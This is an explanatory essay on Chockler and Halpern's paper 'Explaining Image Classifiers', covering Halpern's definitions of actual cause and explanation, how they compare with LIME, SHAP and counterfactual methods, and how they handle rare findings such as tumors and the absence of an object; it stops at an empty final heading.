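# Chockler and Halpern's "Explaining Image Classifiers"

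## The question the paper asks and the causal models it uses

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) is a theoretical paper about what it takes to explain why a neural network gave an image its label. Its authors are the computer scientists Hana Chockler, of King's College London, and Joseph Halpern, of Cornell University. They posted a preprint in January 2024 and published the paper that November in the proceedings of KR 2024, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning held in Hanoi. Halpern, who died in February 2026 according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), had worked for more than two decades on a mathematical definition of what it means for one event to cause another, and had built a definition of explanation on it. The paper applies both definitions to image classifiers.

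An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a grid of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat" or "tumor". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with many numerical coefficients set by a training algorithm rather than a human designer. A person could read every coefficient and still not know why a particular brain scan was labeled "tumor". Chockler and Halpern want explanations because a good one can raise a user's confidence in the result, and one that makes no sense can indicate a fault in the system. But researchers have never agreed on what an explanation is, let alone what makes one good.

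The paper makes two main claims. The first is about earlier work by Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), who set out to assess popular explanation methods with Halpern's definition in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. Chockler and Halpern show that they used an altered version, and that the alterations can change what counts as an explanation. The second claim is that the original definition, essentially unchanged, handles two kinds of case that had troubled other approaches: rare findings, such as a tumor, and absences, as when a classifier reports "no tumor". Chockler and Halpern support both claims with theorems and invented examples. They ran no experiments, so every measurement of how explanation methods perform comes from other people's work or from Chockler's other papers.

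### Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation

In one experiment from that related work, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same people judged the same pictures both times, a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not for most of it.

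Those explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more. A patch's score is its weight in that sum. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the high-scoring patches were on the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

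LIME is a form of feature attribution, which explains an output by scoring the importance of each input feature. Another is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature is revealed, with features revealed one at a time. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all orders. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its average output.

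A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly changed input that gets a different output, instead of giving scores. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. For an image classifier, the explanation would be a lightly edited picture that gets another label.

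The two kinds of explanation give different information. A high score for the fretboard doesn't show whether the label would change if the fretboard did, and the figure of £45,000 doesn't show how much income mattered compared with, say, the applicant's debts. Mothilal and colleagues turned to Halpern's theory because it can describe both kinds in the same terms, starting with causal models.

### Causal models, contexts and interventions

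A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each one's value depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a forest fire as a first example. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. The equation is FF = max(L, MD) if either event is enough to start the fire, and FF = min(L, MD) if the fire needs both.

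Factors outside this model explain why lightning struck and why the arsonist came, and the variables for those factors are called *exogenous*. L, MD and FF, which have equations, are *endogenous*. Formally, a causal model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the range of values R that each variable can take, while F contains one equation for every endogenous variable. The equations work in only one direction. If X = U + Y, then X is 5 when U is 2 and Y is 3, but it does not follow that forcing X to another value would change Y.

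A context, written u, is a setting of the exogenous variables. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, in which no variable affects itself through others. In such a model, a context determines exactly one value for each endogenous variable. These values can be found by solving the equations in order, starting with the variables that depend only on the exogenous ones.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. All the other equations still hold, so the intervention can affect variables that depend on that variable but not those that normally determine it. In the context where lightning strikes and the match drops, setting MD to 0 doesn't stop the fire if either event is enough to cause it, but does if both are needed. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in model M and context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ means that φ would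 be true there after an intervention setting Y to y.

### The classifier as a causal model

Chockler and Halpern adopt a simple model of a classifier from Mothilal and colleagues. Each pixel is an endogenous variable whose value is the pixel's colour and intensity. One further endogenous variable, O, is the output label. Outside factors determine the pixel values, which in turn determine O through an equation that is the trained network itself. The causal graph has only these two steps and omits the network's internal layers, which is useful when the network's owner keeps them secret.

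One can think of the outside factors as whatever produced the picture, such as the animal, the light and the camera. The model doesn't need to describe them, because they only set the pixel values. A context determines the value of every pixel and therefore the label. Chockler and Halpern also assume that some context produces each possible combination of pixel values. Two contexts that produce the same pixels also produce the same label, so the difference between them doesn't matter for any question about the classifier. For practical purposes, then, a context is an input image. A probability distribution over contexts is a distribution over the images the classifier might receive, and intervening on some pixels means editing the picture and running the network again.

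For simplicity, the model assumes that the network returns a single label, that the same pixels always give the same label, and that the pixels have no causal influence on one another. Chockler and Halpern adopt the last assumption for convenience and do not think it holds in general.

### Actual cause

The familiar test for a cause, in law and elsewhere, is the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The loan example is similar, since the bank would have approved the loan but for the low income. The test gives the wrong answer in an example that philosophers of causation have long discussed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw plainly caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she had not thrown.

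The standard model of the story has five variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false): Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). Outside factors determine who throws. The other three equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

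Halpern fixes this by running the but-for test while holding some other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so one can hold BH at 0 while asking what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
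| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row the bottle survives, and Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar move works for Billy. Take away his throw, hold any other variables at their actual values, and the bottle still shatters, because Suzy's rock hits it. (The conference paper has two slips at this point. It prints the second equation as BH = BT ∧ ¬BH, which would make Billy's hit depend on itself, and it names BT as the variable held at 0, although Billy did throw. Halpern's 2015 paper has both right.)

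The general definition has three conditions. Some set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if, first, the facts and the outcome both really occurred. Second, there is a way of changing those facts that would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, the set contains nothing superfluous. Without the third condition, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. In symbols, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u), where X may be one variable or several, if:

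- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There are a setting x′ of X and a (possibly empty) set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3.** No strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, nothing is held in place and the cause is a but-for cause, meaning a smallest set of facts such that changing them alone would have changed the outcome. For Suzy's throw, X is ST, x′ is 0, and W contains only BH.

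A cause can have several members. In the forest where either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, and both occur, neither is a cause by itself, since removing one leaves the other to start it. Removing both prevents the fire, so the pair is the cause and each member is *part of* a cause. Halpern's definition of explanation relies heavily on this distinction between a cause and part of a cause.

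The same conditions apply to a classifier. Mothilal and colleagues give a toy rule with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. Treat the inputs as pixels and take the image in which all three are 1, where the sum is 0.6. Switching off the first pixel lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ = 1 is a cause. Switching off only the second leaves the sum at 0.5, so the output stays the same. Switching off the second and third together lowers the sum to 0.4 and changes the output, so those two form a second cause. SHAP would instead give each pixel a score. If an absent pixel counts as 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the first pixel and 1/6 for each of the others. The ranking is sensible, but the scores alone don't show that the two weak pixels can flip the output only if they change together.

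Every cause in this toy case is a but-for cause because the pixels do not influence one another. Changing some pixels leaves the others at their actual values, so holding the others fixed makes no difference. Halpern's repair matters only where changing one variable would change another, as Suzy's throw affects whether Billy hits.

### How the definition took its present form

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published their first definition in 2001 and a revised one in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Both let the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, one could imagine that Billy had not thrown. This freedom alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl needed an extra condition to exclude it.

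Getting that condition right proved hard. Mark Hopkins and Pearl gave a counterexample to the 2001 wording in which a prisoner dies if either B fires a gun that A has loaded for him or C fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 revision fixed this case but not others. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote caused the man to survive, because the definition allows us to suppose that the coffee was poisoned.

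Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be held only at their actual values. The coffee actually has no poison in it, so the antidote alone is no longer a cause. The antidote and the assassin's restraint together still are, which Halpern found tolerable. The change also made the extra condition unnecessary. The 2015 definition is stricter than both earlier ones, since Halpern proved that any part of a cause under it is a cause under both of them, while the reverse can fail.

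What counts as a cause still depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits SH and BH, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, so neither throw is a cause without the other. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one could hope for was to show that it is useful. His book *Actual Causality* (2016) sets out the definition of explanation that he and Chockler later applied to image classifiers.

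## Necessity and sufficiency in Halpern's definition and in feature attribution

Actual causation concerns a single context. An explanation is for someone who is unsure which context is real, so Halpern defines explanation relative to K, the set of contexts that person considers possible. For a classifier, K is a set of images, and an explanation of the label "cat" is a set of pixel values that meets certain conditions across K.

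### Sufficient causes

The definition builds on the notion of a sufficient cause. Some facts X = x are a sufficient cause of an outcome φ in a context u if:

- **SC1.** X = x and φ both hold in u.
- **SC2.** At least one of the facts in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in u. The rest of that cause may lie outside X = x.
- **SC3.** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′. In other words, forcing X to the values x secures the outcome whatever else is the case.
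- **SC4.** No strict subset of X satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a dry forest and three arsonists. In contexts u₁ and u₂, one match is enough to burn the forest. Arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one in u₁, and all three do in u₂. In u₃ the fire needs two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them. Forcing arsonists 1 and 2 to drop their matches burns the forest in every context, so this pair of matches satisfies SC3. In u₁ the pair is itself an actual cause. In u₂ the only actual cause is all three matches together, and SC2 allows arsonist 3's match to be added to the pair to complete it. In u₃ the pair fails SC1 because arsonist 2 drops nothing.

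The printed example has a small gap. Arsonist 1's match alone is sufficient for the fire in all three contexts, so the pair violates SC4. Adding a fourth context, in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any, would fix this.

### Explanation and partial explanation

An explanation applies these conditions across K. The facts X = x explain φ relative to K if:

- **EX1, necessity.** In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one of the facts in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ, possibly together with other facts.
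- **EX1, sufficiency.** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K.
- **EX2.** No strict subset of X satisfies both parts of EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

The first clause requires less than the name "necessity" suggests. The outcome could still have occurred without the explanation, and only one of the explanation's facts has to be part of a cause. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) extend the definition to any formal model that gives truth values to counterfactual statements, and prove that the extended version agrees with the original in causal models. They also use a variation on the rock-throwing story to show why the clause is so permissive.

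Suppose an observer of the broken bottle knows that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy did or whose rock would have arrived first. K has three contexts: Suzy throws alone, both throw and her rock arrives first, or both throw and his does. Forcing either child to throw shatters the bottle in all three, so each throw is sufficient. But neither throw passes the necessity clause alone, because it is not a cause in the context where the other child's rock arrives first. The pair passes, because whenever both children throw, one of the throws is a cause. If the clause required every fact to be a cause in every context, the observer would have no explanation.

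Halpern and Pass call an explanation nontrivial if K also contains a context where the outcome occurs without X = x. An observer who already knew that both children threw would learn nothing from being told that they did.

Few explanations of a real classifier hold without exception. Halpern therefore defines a partial explanation, which needs a probability distribution over the contexts. Its goodness is a pair of numbers (α, β) such that:

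- α ≤ Pr(some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ, given that X = x and φ hold)
- β ≤ Pr([X ← x]φ)

EX3 stays as it is, and minimality now means that no strict subset of X meets the same two bounds.

The two probabilities, α and β, concern different sets of images. If the explanation of "cat" is the pixels of a cat's head, β is at most the fraction of all images in K that the network would label "cat" if the head were pasted into them. With a tiny head, this may be hardly any image except the original, while with a head that fills most of the frame, it will be many. α is at most the fraction of images in which some pixel of the head is part of a cause of the label, among those that contain the head and are labeled "cat".

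### When sufficiency implies necessity

Checking whether a pixel is part of an actual cause can be laborious, but Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this check is unnecessary for a simple enough classifier. The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions that the pixels are independent, that every combination of pixel values is possible, and that the output depends only on the pixels. It also assumes that some combination of pixel values gives a different output. Under these assumptions, any set of pixels that satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4 also satisfies SC2.

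The proof starts with an image labeled "cat" and a set X of its pixels that guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are. Some edits to the image change the label, and Y is the set of pixels altered by one such edit that alters as few pixels as possible. Y must share at least one pixel with X, because otherwise the edited image would still contain X at its original values and would still be labeled "cat". Editing Y changes the label, and editing only some of Y does not, so Y is a but-for cause. Any pixel that X and Y share is therefore part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

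The argument can fail if one variable influences another. Let A copy B, let C be on if either of them is on, and let B be on. Forcing A on guarantees that C is on, so A is sufficient. But A is not part of any cause. B is a cause by itself, because switching it off also switches off A, and therefore C.

Chockler and Halpern add that, under the theorem's assumptions, one can drop the necessity clause from the definition of explanation. This is safe if K contains every image, but a smaller K might leave out the edited image to which the proof applies sufficiency. If K contains only the original picture, every set of pixels, even the empty set, is sufficient for the label across K, and only the necessity clause can identify the pixels that mattered. The theorem also has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, because the images in which a set of pixels satisfies the necessity clause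 may differ from those in which it is sufficient for the label.

With independent pixels and an unrestricted K, then, a full explanation is simply a smallest set of pixels that guarantees the label.

### The Mothilal definition

Mothilal and colleagues used α and β to compare the two popular families of explanation methods. The features that a counterfactual explanation changes are a but-for cause of the original output, so they took counterfactual methods to track α, which they computed as the probability that changing X alone can change the output.

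They interpret feature attribution as tracking β. LIME's weight for a feature estimates how much more often the output occurs when the feature has its original value than when it does not, which is a difference between two values of β. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) later made the link exact for SHAP in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, proving that the quantity SHAP assigns to a set of features is the probability that fixing those features produces the output. A SHAP score is therefore an average of changes in β across many sets of features.

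α and β can favour different features. One of Mothilal and colleagues' examples is a rule that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, for inputs between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 1, LIME and SHAP give x₁ far more weight. Yet lowering x₂ to 0.49 is enough to change the output, so a counterfactual method may well single out x₂.

Chockler and Halpern identify three ways the Mothilal definition differs from Halpern's. The Mothilal definition requires that in each context some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself, without outside facts. Its version of actual cause lets the investigator set other features to values they did not have. It also fixes K as the set of all contexts, so the investigator cannot restrict K to the contexts that matter.

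Theorem 2 shows that anyone who meets the Mothilal conditions, in their but-for form, also meets Halpern's. A set of pixel values X = x is a partial explanation with goodness (α, β), both above zero, if three things hold:

- Forcing X to x yields the label with probability at least β.
- No strict subset of X achieves that.
- Among images that contain X = x and have the label, changing X alone can change the label in at least a fraction α.

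Halpern's necessity condition requires only that at least one pixel in X be part of a cause. If changing X can change the label, then changing some minimal subset of X can too. That subset is a cause, so X meets the condition.

### An example with three pixels

The converse of Theorem 2 is false. Chockler and Halpern's counterexample is an election with three voters in which one vote is enough to elect the candidate. It also works with three pixels, A, B and C, and a classifier that outputs 1 if any of them is on. All eight possible images are equally likely, and the proposed explanation of output 1 is "A is on".

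Switching A on gives output 1 in all eight images, so β is 1 under both definitions. Only four images count toward α, the ones in which A is already on.

| A, B, C | Smallest change that turns the output to 0 | Is "A is on" part of a cause? | Does switching off A alone suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Switch off A | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | Switch off A and B | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | Switch off A and C | Yes | No |
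| 1, 1, 1 | Switch off A, B and C | Yes | No |

Under Halpern's definition, α is 1, and "A is on", "B is on" and "C is on" are each a full explanation. Under the but-for reading of the Mothilal definition, α is 1/4, and the only full explanation is that all three pixels are on. That seems wrong, because the classifier needs only one pixel to be on.

However, this criticism depends on the but-for reading. Mothilal and colleagues' written definition of actual cause lets us suppose that B and C are off, even in an image where they are on. The output then depends on A, so A alone counts as a cause in all four images and α is 1. Read literally, their definition agrees with Halpern's here. But it is so permissive that, as they note, it makes every feature a cause in their toy linear rule, including the two weak ones, and they turn to but-for causes to tell the features apart. Their formula for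 α and their experiments both use the but-for test, so Chockler and Halpern's objection applies to those, though not to the written definition.

Real pictures can resemble the three-pixel case. A network might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Let K contain the original picture and every version of it with some parts covered. If each of the three regions is enough for the label, each is an explanation under Halpern's definition. None of them passes the but-for test in the full picture, because covering one leaves the others visible. Chockler and Halpern conclude that the Mothilal definition accepts only the conjunction of all three. This is correct if each region counts as a single unit. If the network needs every pixel of a region, one whole region plus a single pixel from each of the others would satisfy the definition,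 but this is not a much more natural explanation.

Halpern's version is useful for finding out what the network could have relied on. The but-for version is better for finding out what would change the label, since under Halpern's version "A is on" has an α of 1 even in images where switching A off doesn't change the label. Chockler returned to the but-for version in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), which defines a necessary explanation as a smallest set of pixels such that masking only those pixels changes the label.

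### Tests of LIME and SHAP

In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used three tabular datasets about income and credit: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with 8 features each, and German-Credit, with 20. For 200 random test inputs per dataset, they had two programs try to generate between one and eight counterfactuals by changing only the feature ranked first, second or third. The necessity score is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the programs found. To measure sufficiency, they held the ranked feature fixed, let the others vary, and recorded how far this share fell.

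On German-Credit, no top-three feature scored above 50% for necessity and many scored below 30%, while the features outside the top three together reached almost 100%. Sufficiency was near zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. LendingClub was a partial exception because one feature, the lender's own loan grade, dominates it. Changing LIME's top feature in that dataset almost always produced a single counterfactual.

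Some of these results follow from the set-up. Seventeen features together should score higher than any one feature, and few of the 20 features could guarantee an output alone. The necessity score also counts only distinct counterfactuals. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can supply at most six of the eight counterfactuals requested, however necessary it is. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from a hospital dataset with 222 features, where LIME's third-ranked feature yielded almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second.

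Chockler and Halpern write that these results apply "essentially without change" to their own paper. That is fair for sufficiency, since β is the same quantity in both definitions, but less clear for necessity. The experiments used the but-for test, and a feature that fails it may still be part of a larger cause, as A is in three of the four images above. A low score therefore does not show that α is low in Halpern's sense. Also, neither pair of definitions was tested on images, which have tens of thousands of inputs.

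Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, ran a similar test, again on tabular data, about oil and gas prospects. They trained four classifiers and compared the average necessity and sufficiency of the features at each rank. In two of the four, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked second were more necessary than those they ranked first. But these two classifiers are closely related, because one is a naive Bayes model and the other is a vote in which that model has five of the seven votes. SHAP's rankings matched sufficiency quite well in all four, which fits the view that attribution tracks β.

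The nearest evidence for images comes from Kelly and Chockler, who ranked pixels with three tools and measured how many of the top-ranked pixels three networks needed to give the original label when everything else was masked. The networks needed about 14% of the image on average with LIME's ranking, and about 4% with the ranking from ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues develop. With Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal layers, the number ranged from about 2,600 pixels on one network to more than 30,000 on another. So LIME's top pixels can be sufficient as a group, even though single top features in the 2021 tests were not. But this experiment covers only the masked background, and measuring β would require pasting the same pixels into many different images.

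### Other measures of necessity and sufficiency

Other researchers define necessity and sufficiency differently, and their choices greatly affect the results in the three-pixel example. Watson and colleagues, who object to Mothilal and colleagues' assumption that features are independent, measure necessity as the probability that the feature is present given the output. "A is on" scores 4/7, because A is on in four of the seven images with output 1. Their method also handles multiple explanations by reporting all the smallest sufficient sets together. "A is on", "B is on" and "C is on" have a joint necessity of 1. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for regions of inputs, and multiply the probability of the output inside the region by the probability of its absence outside. For the images with A on, the product is 1 × 1/4.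 Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, call features sufficient if keeping them preserves the model's average prediction, and necessary if removing them returns it to an uninformed baseline. They then search for small sets that do well on a weighted mix of both. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use the approach closest to Halpern's. His definition of actual cause needs only one set of variables that, when held at their actual values, reveals that the output depends on the cause. They average over many such sets to get a graded score, which can be estimated by sampling. In their example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. SHAP divides the responsibility for one woman's rejection about equally between her gender and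 her poor credit, while their score ranks gender first.

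## Dependent pixels, rare findings and absent objects

Halpern's definition of cause and the but-for test can give different results only when variables influence one another. Chockler and Halpern give a small example with pixels.

### Two coupled pixels

Two pixels each have their own power supply. The first lights up whenever its power is on. The second lights up only if its power is on and the first is dark. A classifier outputs "active" if either pixel is lit. The equations are the same as for Suzy and Billy's rocks, with power in place of throws and light in place of hits.

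Suppose all four combinations of power are equally likely, and the proposed explanation of "active" is "the first pixel is powered". Forcing that power on lights the first pixel in all four contexts, so β is 1. Only the two contexts in which the first pixel already has power count toward α. In one, the second pixel has no power, so cutting the first pixel's power leaves both dark and changes the label. In the other, the second pixel also has power, so it lights up when the first pixel's power is cut, and the output is still "active". The but-for test therefore gives an α of 1/2. Under Halpern's definition, we can keep the second pixel dark, as it actually was, while cutting the first pixel's power. The label then changes in both contexts, and α is 1.

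For "the second pixel is powered", β is also 1, but α is 1/2 under either test. When both pixels have power, the second is dark and its power is not part of any cause. So the but-for test gives the two power supplies the same score, while Halpern's definition gives a higher score to the supply that actually lit a pixel.

Chockler and Halpern add that existing tools would still pick out the first pixel, even though these tools ignore the coupling. This is because masking the first pixel in a stored picture does not light up the second, so the tool in effect holds the second pixel at its actual value, as Halpern's definition does. The but-for test does fail on this example, but the tools get the right answer.

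### The dispute over independence

Chockler and Halpern assume for convenience that pixels are independent, but they expect the pixels of real pictures to depend on one another. For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They say that no current approach seems to handle such structure, and that good explanations will need to.

Two years later, Chockler took the opposite view. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that treating pixels as independent is accurate, not just convenient, because a network classifies data, and covering one part of a picture changes no pixel elsewhere. They point to a set of photographs with random patches of colour laid over them. Each is still a valid image, and the pixels around the patch are unchanged. In their view, pixels are linked only by correlation, which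 arises because pictures come from a world with causes in it. They make a possible exception for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use those to choose a label.

The 2026 argument is right if the question is what the network would output for an edited picture. It also fits the formal definition in the 2024 paper, which counts variables as causally independent if setting some of them leaves the others unchanged. The ear and the eye meet that condition, so they are a poor example of dependence. But asking what the network would have output if the scene had been different requires a model of the scene, in which removing the cat also removes its shadow. Even when pixels are independent, pasting a cat's head into every image in K produces many pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the network may treat them differently from ordinary photographs.

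One way to represent dependence is to build the causal model from concepts instead of pixels. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine a causal model of concepts, a function that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier itself. Changing one concept also changes any that depend on it, and the classifier then labels the resulting image. They tested a proof of concept on classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They score a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that, where both the concept and the output were absent, introducing the concept would have produced the output. This partly meets Chockler and Halpern's request, but someone has to supply the causal model and the image-making function, and errors in either will carry over into the explanations.

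### How one pixel can explain "no tumor"

Rare findings cause trouble even when pixels are independent. Chockler and Halpern note that fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumor in their lifetime. Suppose K contains 10,000 scans, 100 of them with tumors, and the network labels them all correctly. Take one dark pixel from a clear scan, where another scan has a bright tumor pixel. If we force this pixel to be dark in all 10,000 scans, the output is still "no tumor" in about 9,900 of them, so β is about 0.99.

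α is high too. In most clear scans with this dark pixel, brightening it together with the other pixels of the tumor would change the label, which makes the pixel part of a cause. By both measures, a single dark pixel is an excellent explanation of "no tumor", yet no doctor would accept it. The label "tumor" does not have this problem, because forcing one bright pixel into every scan would leave β near 0.01.

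Halpern's lenient necessity clause is partly responsible, because it accepts part of a cause. That gave the sensible answer in the election with three voters, but here it allows a useless explanation. Under the Mothilal definition, the dark pixel's α would be close to zero, since changing that pixel alone would hardly ever produce "tumor".

As a remedy, Chockler and Halpern propose basing the probability on scans of patients with suspected tumors and setting both α and β very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites, with values that make a tumor there improbable.

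Let r be the share of scans that the network labels "tumor", and assume that fixing the chosen pixels never turns a clear scan into a tumor scan. To reach a given β, fixing the pixels must change the label of at least a fraction 1 − (1 − β)/r of the tumor scans. The 40% in the table is an invented figure for patients suspected of having a tumor.

| Share of scans labeled "tumor" (r) | β required | Tumor scans that must change to "no tumor" |
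|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | None |
| 1% | 0.999 | 90% |
| 40% | 0.99 | 97.5% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.6 | None |

A β of 0.99 is therefore a strict threshold among suspected patients but worthless in the general population. Raising β to 0.999 would solve most of the problem without changing the population.

### What counts as an explanation of absence

With suitable probabilities, both clauses apply to "no tumor" much as they do to "tumor". The sufficiency clause requires that copying the chosen pixels from this scan into others yields "no tumor" with high probability. The necessity clause requires that at least one of those pixels belongs to a smallest set of pixels that would yield "tumor" if changed.

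Chockler and Halpern compare explaining an object's absence to a radiologist explaining a negative finding to another expert. The radiologist points to the most suspicious regions and says why they are harmless. Saying that certain pixels could not be part of a tumor corresponds to sufficiency, and saying which pixels would have to look different for there to be a tumor corresponds to necessity.

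The comparison works only if the explanation concentrates on a few regions. The paper suggests making β "sufficiently small", so that the explanation becomes the smallest set of regions with total probability β. This conflicts with the earlier advice to keep β very close to 1. If 40% of scans show tumors, the single dark pixel again counts as an explanation for any β up to 0.6. A β of 0.8 might be a workable compromise, since the pixels would have to rule out half of the tumors. But these pixels would tend to come from places where tumors are common across patients, which may not be where this scan looks suspicious. An ambiguous shadow is also a poor guarantee of "no tumor" when copied into other scans, so the search for a smallest set would tend to avoid it.

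The paper's other suggestion is to restrict K to contexts in which all the unsuspicious regions are white or another neutral colour. This is better because β can stay high. (White is an odd choice for brain MRI, where tumors look light, as the paper says.) However, someone must first decide which regions are suspicious, which is a large part of the radiologist's skill.

Chockler and Halpern conclude that absence and rare events require a different probability distribution but no change to the definition. The definition's wording can indeed stay the same, but for the same network and scan, the explanation may be one dark pixel or a survey of the whole brain, depending on K, the probabilities and the two thresholds. Some of this variation is intended, because Halpern wanted explanations to depend on what a person considers possible. However, the definition does not help a hospital choose these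 settings, and most of the medical judgment goes into that choice.

### The net of pixels

Domain knowledge can give simpler explanations, though perhaps less natural ones. If the size of the smallest tumor is known, "no tumor" can be explained by a net of dark pixels too closely spaced for a tumor to fit between them. In a scan of 300 by 300 pixels where the smallest tumor is 15 pixels across, one dark pixel every 10 pixels in each direction is enough. That makes 900 pixels, or 1% of the image. Chockler and Halpern require only that the spacing be smaller than the tumor, but for a round tumor and a square grid it must be less than about 0.7 of the tumor's diameter, because the widest gaps are diagonal.

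If tumors are always light, the net of 900 dark pixels is good evidence that the patient has none, but it may not explain the network's output. The sufficiency clause requires the network to output "no tumor" when those pixels are stamped onto other scans, including scans with a large tumor. About 99% of that tumor's pixels would stay bright, so the network might well still label the scan "tumor". Only a test on the network could settle this, and the paper doesn't include one.

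Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the net would not work for explaining "no cat". A dark pixel on an MRI scan rules out a tumor at that spot, but cats come in so many colours that hardly any pixel value rules out a cat. They suggest narrowing the search with other knowledge, such as ignoring the sea in a seascape because cats are not marine animals. But the classifier may not have learned this and could mistake a patch of waves for a cat.

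According to the paper, existing tools cannot explain absence because they start by ranking the pixels of the image, then add them in that order until the network gives the original label. Since a brain tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, all pixels are equally important for its absence, so the tools have no basis for a ranking. However, the paper also mentions the "most likely tumor sites", which suggests that some pixels matter more than others. Those sites could be ranked, but only with information from other patients' scans.

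A network may well label a completely masked scan "no tumor", in which case no pixels are needed to keep the label. Chockler and colleagues note that the explanation is then the empty set under the single-context definition that ReX uses.

### Later work on absence

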